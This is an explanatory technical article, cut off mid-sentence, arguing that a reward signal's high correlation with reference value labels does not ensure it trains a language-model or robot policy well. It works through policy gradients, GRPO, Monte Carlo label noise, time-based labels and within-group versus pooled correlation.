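# Why a reward signal that correlates with reference values may still train a policy badly

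## Rewards, values and the labels used to check them

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores instead of worked examples. The system produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the number usually comes either from a program that checks the answer, as with a maths problem, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A common and easy way to judge whether a score is good enough to train on is to check that it correlates highly with separate estimates of how good each output, or partial output, is. But a high correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a score to train a model well.

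### One maths problem, solved in steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a language model's solution to a small algebra problem. The problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The model calls the numerator $x$, sets $x/(3x-7)=2/5$, cross-multiplies to $5x=2(3x-7)$ and expands to $5x=6x-14$, from which one more line gives $x=14$.

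The *state* $s$ is the problem plus the lines written so far, and an *action* $a$ is the next line. (Models actually write one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, but the definitions are the same.) The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. Running the policy to the end produces a complete solution $\tau$.

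The *reward signal* $R(\tau)$ is the number that training tries to increase, on average over the policy's own solutions:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

The *true objective* is what the developer wants, measured independently of that signal:

$$J^*(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R^*(\tau)]$$

Here $R^*$ is 1 if the final answer is 14 and 0 otherwise, so $J^*$ over many problems is the fraction answered correctly. An *outcome reward*, one score for the finished solution, matches $R^*$ exactly if the answer checker makes no mistakes. A *process reward*, also called a dense reward, scores the intermediate steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) covers both with one formula, the expected sum of rewards over all steps. Under an outcome reward, every term except the last is zero.

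Three further quantities describe how well things are going partway through:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^*\mid s]$$
$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^*\mid s,a]$$
$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

The *value* $V$ is the expected final outcome if policy $\pi$ continues from state $s$. In the algebra problem, this is the chance of reaching 14. The *action value* $Q$ is the expected final outcome if the policy continues from $s$ after a particular next line. The *advantage* $A$ is how much better that line is than the policy's average from $s$.

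Suppose the model has written $x/(3x-7)=2/5$. With probability 0.6 it cross-multiplies correctly, and then it reaches the correct answer, 14, nine times in ten. With probability 0.3 it writes $5x=6x-7$, forgetting to double the 7, and still reaches 14 one time in ten. With probability 0.1 it tries out values of $x$, which works six times in ten. The value of the state is $0.6\times0.9+0.3\times0.1+0.1\times0.6=0.63$. Subtracting this value from each success rate gives advantages of $+0.27$, $-0.53$ and $-0.03$. Trying out values has a slightly negative advantage, even though it succeeds more often than not, because the model's average success rate from this state is higher.

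Each of these numbers depends on the policy. A weaker model continuing from the same lines would have a lower value. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to divide credit among a model's actions, states more generally that a different continuation policy defines a different quantity. In text generation, the current state and the action fully determine the next state, because the new line is added to the existing ones. With an outcome reward, the action value of a line therefore equals the value of the state $s'$ that it leads to, and the advantage is $V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)$.

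### From scores to a changed policy

Training nudges $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ most steeply. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive that direction from the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns a hopeless sum over all possible solutions into an average over sampled ones:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

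Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The reward scales the step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it.

Multiplying every line's log-probability gradient by the reward of the whole solution is crude, because a good line in a failed solution gets the same weight as the mistake that ruined it. The advantage (here computed for the reward in training) can replace $R(\tau)$ to reduce noise without changing the expected gradient. The probabilities of all actions at a state sum to 1, so the log-probability gradients there average to zero under the policy. Subtracting any amount that depends only on the state therefore changes nothing in expectation.

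Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, write the update for a group of $G$ sampled solutions to a problem $q$ in a form that covers many methods:

$$u=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_h c_{g,h}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{g,h}\mid q,a_{g,<h})$$

Here $a_{g,h}$ is token $h$ of solution $g$, and the number $c_{g,h}$ is that token's *credit*. The optimiser and safeguards may transform $u$ afterwards, but once the policy has produced its solutions, the reward signal affects $u$ only through the credits.

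Methods differ in how they turn rewards into credits. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), for years the standard choice, trains a second network of roughly the policy's size to estimate values. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group-relative policy optimisation*, GRPO, which drops that network and compares solutions to the same problem with one another:

$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

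Every token of solution $g$ then gets the credit $A_g$. If two of eight solutions reach 14, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each token of the two correct solutions gets a credit of about $+1.73$, and each token of the six wrong ones about $-0.58$. (Zhang's survey gives the formula without dividing by the standard deviation, and some methods leave that division out.) *DeepSeekMath* also has a version for process rewards. It normalises the step scores across the group in the same way, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards.

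### Where reference value labels come from

Nobody can look up the exact value of a partial solution, so to check a reward signal, a developer needs a *reference value label*, an estimate of that value that does not come from the signal.

The most literal way to get one is to let a model finish the partial solution several times and count the successes. The resulting *Monte Carlo label* is

$$\hat V(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{continuation } j \text{ reaches the right answer}]$$

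In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this idea to label the steps of maths solutions without human help. They call the formula above soft estimation, and also define a hard version that gives a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. LLemma-7B wrote the eight continuations for each step. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the hard labels and used it to train two other models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. The labels therefore reflected LLemma-7B's chances of success, not those of the policies being trained.

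People can also grade steps directly. For the dataset PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. These labels judge the step itself, whereas a value predicts how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. The line $5x=6x-7$ is wrong whatever the model writes next, but its action value is above zero if the model sometimes corrects the mistake.

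Some developers use both kinds of label. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), on teaching models to write software tests that reveal bugs, describes a process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels. To check it, the researchers set aside 150 examples with 450 step labels, reviewed the labels by hand and corrected 46, then compared the reward model's yes-or-no prediction for each step with the corrected set.

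When answers can't be checked against a known solution, a larger reward model can stand in for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeat the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The labels apply only to finished answers. Because the gold model can also score whatever the policy writes after training, researchers can measure the true objective, as they have defined it, throughout.

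In robotics, reference values can be obtained with even less work, from elapsed time. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) take videos of experts performing a task and give frame $t$ of $T$ the value $t/T$, assuming that an expert makes steady progress. The same rule would give the third of six lines in the algebra problem a value of 0.5, whether or not the hard part was over. Ma and colleagues showed a vision-language model the frames in shuffled order, had it estimate how complete the task was in each, and compared its estimates with the true order.

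All of these labels contain some noise, and a disagreement between score and label may be the label's fault.

### Measuring the agreement

Let $r_i$ be the reward signal's score for item $i$ and $v_i$ its label. *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points $(v_i,r_i)$ lie to a straight line:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

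*Pearson correlation* runs from $-1$ to 1 and doesn't change if you add a constant to all the scores or multiply them all by a positive number. *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks, so the lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on, and the labels are ranked the same way. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect it as long as their order stays the same, even if the gaps between them change. *Pairwise ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs with different labels that the scores put in the right order. The same rescaling doesn't affect it either, and random guessing gets half the pairs right on average.

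Suppose four partial solutions have labels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and scores 1, 2, 3 and 10. The scores put the solutions in the same order as the labels, so Spearman is 1 and pairwise accuracy is 100%. Pearson is only 0.89 because the last score is far above the line through the other three. Swapping the two middle scores lowers Pearson to 0.82, Spearman to 0.8 and pairwise accuracy to 83% (five of six pairs).

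The choice of items matters as much as the choice of formula. A *pooled correlation* covers states or outputs from many problems at once. A *within-group correlation* compares only alternatives for the same problem or from the same state. The difference is large for reward models that learn from human preferences, because the usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, looks only at differences between two answers to one prompt:

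$$P(y_w\text{ preferred to }y_l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_w)-R(y_l))}}$$

Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The preference data therefore don't determine that amount, and it may differ from prompt to prompt. Such offsets don't affect comparisons within a prompt, but they can badly distort a Pearson or Spearman correlation pooled across prompts. Gao and colleagues handled the simplest case, a single offset for a whole reward model, by shifting each model's scores so that the untrained policy's average score was zero.

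### What makes a reward signal useful

None of these measures mentions training. *Training usefulness* is how much the true objective improves when a starting policy $\pi_0$ trains on the signal $R$ with a stated method $M$ and budget $B$:

$$U(R;\pi_0,M,B)=J^*(\pi_{R,M,B})-J^*(\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_{R,M,B}$ is the policy that comes out. A reward signal has no usefulness apart from the other three arguments, and experiments show each of them at work. With the reward model held fixed, Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion. They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score; reinforcement learning reached the higher peak on the gold model.

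The ranking of two rewards can reverse depending on how the training budget is measured. Singh and colleagues compared a process reward built from Monte Carlo labels with plain GRPO using an outcome reward, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The process reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead after equal numbers of updates, but 14.3 points behind at equal numbers of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time, because generating the continuations used to compute the labels took up most of the tokens. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues instead measure optimisation by KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point.

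Measuring $U$ means training policies, usually many of them. Singh and colleagues expected effects about as small as the variation between random seeds, and needed 1,668 training runs on six small models to resolve them. Even then, the result may be hard to attribute to the reward, because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure all confound its effect. The correlation check avoids both problems. It needs a fixed set of labelled items and one pass of the reward signal over them, and the same set can be reused for the next candidate. Ma and colleagues write that judging value models by the policies trained on them "quickly becomes very expensive", and they offer their rank correlation as a lightweight substitute that also predicts how well policies will learn. Lightman and colleagues judged their reward models by best-of-$n$ selection and deliberately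 left reinforcement learning of the policy out of the study.

If the credit for every action equalled its exact advantage under the current policy for the true objective $J^*$, a small enough step along the expected update would increase $J^*$. A correlation of 0.9 with the labels on a fixed set of partial solutions is much weaker evidence that training will improve the policy. It doesn't show where the remaining disagreement lies, and it was measured on text that the policy may stop writing once training begins.

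## How reliable reference value labels are

A Monte Carlo label has a random error that shrinks with the number of continuations, and systematic errors that don't.

### Sampling noise and the correlation ceiling

Take a state with true value $p$. Each continuation counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, so it has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $k$ independent continuations divides that variance by $k$:

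$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V\mid p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

The noise is zero for states from which the policy always succeeds or always fails, and largest for states from which it succeeds half the time ($p=0.5$). In those states, a label from eight continuations has a standard deviation of 0.18 and is off by 0.25 or more nearly three times in ten.

Advantage estimates are less reliable than value labels because each is the difference between two noisy labels. In the algebra problem, trying out values of $x$ had a true advantage of $-0.03$. With eight continuations from each of the two states involved, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24, so it is only slightly more likely to have the right sign than the wrong one. Reducing the standard deviation to half the size of the advantage would take about 2,100 continuations from each state.

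The noise also limits how well any score can correlate with the labels. Write the label as $L=V+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error. A reward signal that has never seen the continuations can't predict $\varepsilon$, so its covariance with $L$ equals its covariance with $V$. But $\varepsilon$ still adds to the variance of $L$, which appears in the denominator of the correlation. Hence

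$$\operatorname{corr}(R,L)=\operatorname{corr}(R,V)\,\sqrt{\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\mathbb{E}[V(1-V)]/k}$$

The label's *reliability*, $\lambda$, is the share of its variance that reflects real differences in value. A perfect score, with $R=V$, has a correlation of only $\sqrt\lambda$ with the labels.

If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $\operatorname{Var}(V)=1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[V(1-V)]=1/6$, so the reliability is $\lambda=k/(k+2)$. The ceiling is 0.82 with four continuations and 0.94 with sixteen. If the states are instead steps of one problem, with values near 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance of the true values is 0.0025, while the noise variance at $k=16$ is about 0.0155. Reliability falls to 0.14 and the ceiling to 0.37.

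| Continuations per label | Ceiling, values uniform on 0 to 1 | Ceiling, values near 0.5 with standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

So labels that look dependable in a pooled correlation can be nearly useless for comparing steps of the same problem. A within-group correlation of 0.35 on sixteen-continuation labels could come from an almost perfect signal. In the pooled case, a correlation of 0.9 on eight-continuation labels is already at the ceiling, and a developer who sees 0.95 should ask how that happened. Luck in a small sample is one possibility. Another is that the true values bunch near 0 and 1, where there's little noise, which raises the ceiling. A reward model that trained on the same labels may also have memorised their errors. (The formula is exact for Pearson correlation only. Noise scrambles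 ranks as well, but by an amount that depends on the shape of the distribution.)

Sampling more continuations makes the labels more reliable, but raising the ceiling to 0.9 in the single-problem example takes more than 420 per step. *R-PRM* (2025), a paper on training process reward models, lists the computation they require as a drawback of Monte Carlo labels even at ordinary sample sizes.

### Measuring the same labels twice

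Nobody can compute $\lambda$ from its definition, because the true values are unknown. But a developer can estimate it by making the labels twice, independently. The two sets share only the real differences in value, so the correlation between them is $\lambda$.

Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, made such a comparison in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a language model does chores by choosing one action per turn. (The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* is by a different Zhang.) The audit took four turns from each of 43 recorded episodes, or 172 turns. For each turn, it restored the episode to the moment before the action, executed either the original action or one of four alternatives, and let the same frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, continue to the end of the episode. The label is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after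 the alternatives. This is close to an advantage, but the baseline weights the four alternatives equally instead of using the policy's own average. Each of the five actions got 16 continuations in each of two independent banks, for a total of $43\times4\times5\times16\times2=27{,}520$ continuations.

The two banks agreed at a Pearson correlation of 0.736 but a pooled Spearman correlation of only 0.330. By the square-root rule, a score equal to the true differences would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.86 with either bank. Zhang also compared smaller portions of the first bank with the whole of the second:

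| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson | Pooled Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

The Pearson column rises roughly as expected from sampling noise. Fitting the noise formula to the last row gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.65 for the rows above. The Spearman column hardly changes, probably because most turns made little difference to the outcome and a few made a large one. The few large differences dominate Pearson, whereas Spearman also ranks all the turns near zero, where the order is mostly noise. Consistent with this, only 3 of the 172 differences had error bounds that excluded zero, and 42% of the within-episode pairs tied in at least one bank.

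Agreement was better within episodes. The two banks ordered 103 of the 150 untied pairs the same way, and the median within-episode Spearman correlation was 0.60. The median covers only 29 of the 43 episodes, so the apparent reversal of the single-problem example above is uncertain. The correlation was undefined in the other 14, which happens when all of an episode's labels in a bank are equal. The pooled figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.52. The gap between the two correlations is better established, at 0.41 with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60.

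Labels this noisy can make the same signal look poor or good. Zhang tested a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that graded each turn $-1$, 0 or 1. Its median within-episode Spearman correlation was 0.11 against labels with three continuations per action and 0.78 against the sixteen-continuation labels, though the second figure came from just 13 episodes and its interval reached down to 0. The two figures come from different sets of episodes, so better labels may explain only part of the rise. A second signal, *implicit credit*, uses the probability a model assigns to each action when given how the episode ended. Its correlations were 0.02 and 0.20 respectively, neither clearly different from zero.

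The audit also tested whether such scores help decide where to step in after a failure. For each of 30 failed episodes, Zhang used a score to choose one of the four turns, the first bank to choose the alternative action with the most successes at that turn, and the second bank to measure how well that action did. Stepping in at the turn where the policy was least confident, or where implicit credit was lowest, raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over replaying the original action at the same turn (interval 0.6 to 20.6). This is decent evidence that the procedure finds better actions, but it doesn't show that the scores find better turns, because counting successes might find a good action at almost any turn. When Zhang applied the same counting rule at randomly chosen turns, the score-chosen turns had an advantage of 3.33 points over them (interval $-2.1$ to 13.3), and the judge's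 advantage was 3.54 points (interval 0 to 9.0). Confidence and implicit credit also chose the same turn in 23 of the 30 episodes, so their matching results barely count as separate evidence.

A follow-up on the same failures used new banks and selected among all eligible turns by score. Counting successes had beaten taking the policy's first-listed alternative by 7.5 points in the original set-up, but the advantage in the follow-up was only 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Because the banks and the range of turns both changed, the drop can't be attributed to either change alone.

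Zhang's training pilot was too small to be conclusive. It trained a public 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint for six more updates in two versions. In one, the model that computed the credits received information about what happened next and how the episode ended, while in the other those fields were blank. Both versions started at 77 successes on 128 test tasks. They scored 72 and 70 after three updates, and 70 and 72 after six. The extra information had little chance to affect training, because in the version that had it, only 7 of 96 groups of episodes contained any variation in reward and 9% of turns received a nonzero step credit. The pilot also used only one random seed.

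### Whose success the label measures

With unlimited continuations, the random error disappears and the label converges to the success rate of the policy that wrote them, but training changes that policy. Suppose the algebra model learns to cross-multiply correctly with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, and makes each of its other two moves with probability 0.05, while the success rates after each line stay the same. The value of the state rises from 0.63 to 0.845. The advantage of cross-multiplying shrinks from $+0.27$ to $+0.055$, and the advantage of trying out values falls from $-0.03$ to $-0.245$, so a move that was about average is now a clear mistake. Labels computed before training would not reflect these changes, even if they had no sampling noise.

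The set of labelled states also becomes less representative as training proceeds, because the policy writes partial solutions unlike any in the set. Pan and colleagues describe the same problem for reward models, which have to extrapolate as the policy's output moves further from the text they were trained on.

A wrong step can also lead to a right answer, as the line $5x=6x-7$ does one time in ten. Its soft label averages 0.1, which is its correct value. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so with eight continuations it marks the line as good with probability $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. More sampling makes this worse, raising the probability to 81% with sixteen continuations. The opposite error is common on hard problems. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty after a sound first step, all eight continuations fail two times in three, and the step gets a 0.

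*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares process reward models trained on three kinds of label. The models were tested on ProcessBench, where they must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. A model trained on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1. A model trained on the same samples, with steps labelled by a 72-billion-parameter language model, scored 46.5. A model trained on human labels scored 56.5 with only 264,000 samples.

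The gap was widest on difficult problems. On olympiad problems, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels located the error in 13% of flawed solutions, compared with 36% for the model trained on human labels. It also accepted 41% of the flawless solutions, compared with 87% for the other model. On GSM8K, a set of easy school problems, the Monte Carlo model did better than both models it was compared with.

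Zhang and colleagues then kept only the samples where the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge placed the error at the same step, about 40% of the total. Training on those alone worked clearly better than training on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly as well as training on the judge's labels. Before filtering, noise hid a difference between hard and soft labels, and models trained on either were about equally good. After filtering, the models trained on hard labels were much better at this task.

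Monte Carlo labels' weakness at finding wrong steps may not be an error in the labels, since Zhang and colleagues stress that predicting future success and verifying the current step are different tasks. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers and counted correct final answers, the order of the three reversed, with 65.9% for Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% for the judge's and 64.9% for human ones. Those margins are small, but they show that Monte Carlo labels aren't as bad for picking right answers as they are for finding wrong steps. For a developer who wants sound reasoning, a high correlation with Monte Carlo labels partly reflects agreement about future success rather than about whether the steps are correct.

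### Labels taken from the clock

Labels based on elapsed time have a different weakness. *Value-order correlation*, which Ma and colleagues introduced for robot videos, is the Spearman correlation between a model's scores $v_i$ for the frames of a successful episode and the times $t_i$ at which those frames occur, as fractions of the length $T$:

$$\mathrm{VOC}=\rho_S\big((v_i)_{i=1}^{N},\,(t_i/T)_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

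Any score that rises from each frame to the next gets a perfect 1. A stopwatch would pass.

Some reward models learn from the same kind of label. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VLAC on more than 4,000 hours of human and robot video. VLAC compares two frames and estimates how much the task has advanced from the first to the second. The researchers assume that progress is positively correlated with time, so the training label is the time between the frames as a share of the time remaining. To fix obvious flaws in this label, they give nearly identical frames a 0 and pairs in reverse order a negative label. Such labels can be good enough to train on. With VLAC supplying the reward, success on four real-robot tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Using time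 order to *check* a reward model is riskier, because progress and elapsed time increase together in a successful video, so the check can't show which of them the model is tracking.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model tracks task progress or only elapsed time. The benchmark covers 15 simulated and 20 real manipulation tasks. In its reversal test, a model scores one continuous video of a successful episode played forward and then in reverse. The scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the result is the average of each half's rank correlation with that expected order. A model that only tracks elapsed time gets $+1$ and $-1$, which average to 0. Another test uses long episodes in which the robot returns to similar-looking states after doing more of the work, so the model has to remember what is already done.

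| Model | Value-order correlation | With reversed playback | With recurring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

TOPReward prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of "true" as its score. It ranked third of the 17 models tested without task-specific examples on ordinary value-order correlation, but fifteenth with reversed playback. If its forward half scored as well as before, the backward half must have averaged around $-0.43$, which would mean the scores mostly kept rising while the robot undid its work. The written timestamps had been removed from the video, so the model wasn't simply reading the time. Its 0.91 on recurring states is also suspect, because time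 and progress still advance together in that test.

Reversed video is a limited test because it can show movements that no robot could make, and because RoboMeter, which does well on it, was trained partly on rewound videos. Liu and colleagues also tested real failures, which were harder to score, by staging errors that the robot tried and failed to correct. The score should fall once the failure becomes visible, but TOPReward-32B's score fell in only 28% of these cases. GPT-6.1 Sol's fell in 48%, although its results on forward and reversed video were near-perfect.

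Successful demonstrations contain few such moments. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in the position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, argue that this is why current robot reward models are too generous. In one of their examples, a robot is told to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three reward models they tested still give high scores because the lid ends up nearer the table. They also compared the models with human rankings of robot attempts at the same task. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for tool use, compared with 50% for guessing.

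Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of failure help by adding them to the prompt of one model, which uses Ma and colleagues' method. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, accuracy improved only when the examples also included frame-by-frame scores for the failed attempt, and then by about 10%. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on tasks with no recorded failures. The objection that failures are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect is also partly valid, though Tian and colleagues mainly respond that laboratories already produce plenty of them and throw them away.

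The blind spot can carry over into the trained policy. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two value models with value-order correlations of 0.985 and 0.987. The first was trained on steady progress towards success. The second was also trained to rate the moments when the human operator began to correct a mistake, which people had marked in the demonstrations, below the moments just before and after. In held-out episodes, the first model rated the moment before a mistake above the moment of correction 30% of the time, and the second did so 74% of the time.

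Qin and colleagues then used each model to weight the actions in a set of imperfect demonstrations, so that a robot would imitate the useful parts more than the mistakes. Over 80 trials on four tasks, the first model's policy succeeded 50 times and the second's 64 times, while a policy that imitated every action equally succeeded 33 times. Four tasks on one robot arm is a small test, and weighted imitation is not reinforcement learning. Still, the two models' value-order correlations differed by only 0.002, which did not indicate the gap in success. A developer who used only that measure would have preferred a third value model, RoboMeter, which scored 0.994 but rated the moment before a mistake above the correction only 9% of the time.

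## Which differences between scores reach the policy update

Even with perfect labels, a signal can correlate highly with reference values because of differences that have no effect on training. A policy can make one action more likely only by making other actions at the same state less likely, so its update depends on how those actions compare with one another, not on how good the state is overall.

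### Why offsets cancel

Let $b(s)$ be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Adding it to the reward for every action at $s$ adds this term to the expected gradient:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The first step uses the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$ again. The argument holds for any function $b(s)$ of the state, even one that estimates the state's value poorly.

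A choice between two actions shows what remains. Language models compute a raw number, a *logit*, for each option and turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the actions have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the first logit is

$$p(1-p)(R_1-R_2)$$

With $p=0.5$, rewards of 101 and 100 give an expected update of 0.25, and so do rewards of 1 and 0.

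Offsets do affect the noise. With rewards of 101 and 100, a sample of the first action moves its logit by $+50.5$, and a sample of the second moves that same logit by $-50$. It takes about 40,000 samples to average the noise down to the size of the 0.25 signal. Subtracting 100.5 from both rewards makes every sample give exactly 0.25, so practical methods subtract a baseline. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of $G$ outputs, including the output being scored. Before the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoids the shrinkage by comparing each output with the mean of the others.

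When whole answers are scored, the comparison that matters is between answers to the same prompt. Preference data leave each prompt's offset undetermined, but this does no harm because the offset is the same for all of those answers. When single steps are scored, the comparison that matters is between possible next lines after the same text. The policy never chooses between the third and fifth lines of a solution, so they are not alternatives. Offsets at intermediate steps can do harm if a method adds up the scores of successive steps.

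### Two signals that a pooled correlation misjudges

Suppose a policy opens each of two problems with one of two lines, chosen with equal probability. The action values of the lines are 0.9 and 0.8 for problem A, and 0.2 and 0.1 for problem B. A reward signal scores them 0.8 and 0.9 for A, and 0.1 and 0.2 for B. The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.96, yet in both problems the worse line has the higher score. The policy's average chance of success starts at 0.50. Training it to always choose the higher-scoring line lowers that to 0.45, while training it to always choose the better line would have raised it to 0.55.

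Splitting the correlation into two parts explains the result. Let $\eta_v$ and $\eta_r$ be the shares of the variance in values and scores that come from differences between problems. Then

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\eta_v\eta_r}\;\rho_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-\eta_v)(1-\eta_r)}\;\rho_{\text{within}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the problem averages and $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each problem's average from its scores and values. In the example both shares are 0.98, so the pooled correlation is $0.98\times1+0.02\times(-1)=0.96$. Getting every comparison right instead of wrong would only raise it to 1. A score that gave both lines their problem's average value would reach 0.99, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

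Conversely, scores that correlate weakly with the action values can still train the policy correctly. Suppose the action values are 0.9 and 0.7 for one problem and 0.2 and 0.0 for the other, again with equal probabilities. The state values are 0.8 and 0.1, so the exact advantages are $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ in both problems. Used as scores, these advantages have a pooled correlation of only 0.27 with the action values, because they omit the large difference in difficulty between the problems. They still give exactly the correct expected gradient, because they differ from the action values by an amount that depends only on the state.

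A developer who required a pooled correlation of 0.9 would keep the signal that makes the policy worse and reject the one that trains it correctly. The within-group correlation is $-1$ for the first signal and $+1$ for the second, but measuring it takes many continuations.

### Why the size of the differences matters

A within-group correlation has a blind spot of its own, because it ignores how large the score differences are. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each possible output to a prompt, and takes a small step along the gradient for the reward signal $R$. To first order, the true objective changes at the rate

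$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)\big(R^*(y)-\bar R^*\big)$$

where the bars denote averages under the policy. Outputs that the policy rarely writes hardly count. If there are $n$ equally likely outputs, the sum simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\rho_{\text{within}}\cdot\operatorname{SD}(R)\cdot\operatorname{SD}(R^*)$$

So progress on a prompt depends on how well the scores agree with the true outcomes, how widely the scores spread, and how widely the true outcomes spread, but correlation measures only the agreement.

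Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the second. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward over the outputs that the current policy writes for one prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,y)]$$

By accuracy they mean pairwise ranking accuracy against the true reward. Shrinking the gaps between scores leaves it unchanged but lowers the variance.

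Their main theorem gives a minimum time for training to have any effect. It assumes that rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, that the policy writes text token by token with softmax probabilities, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

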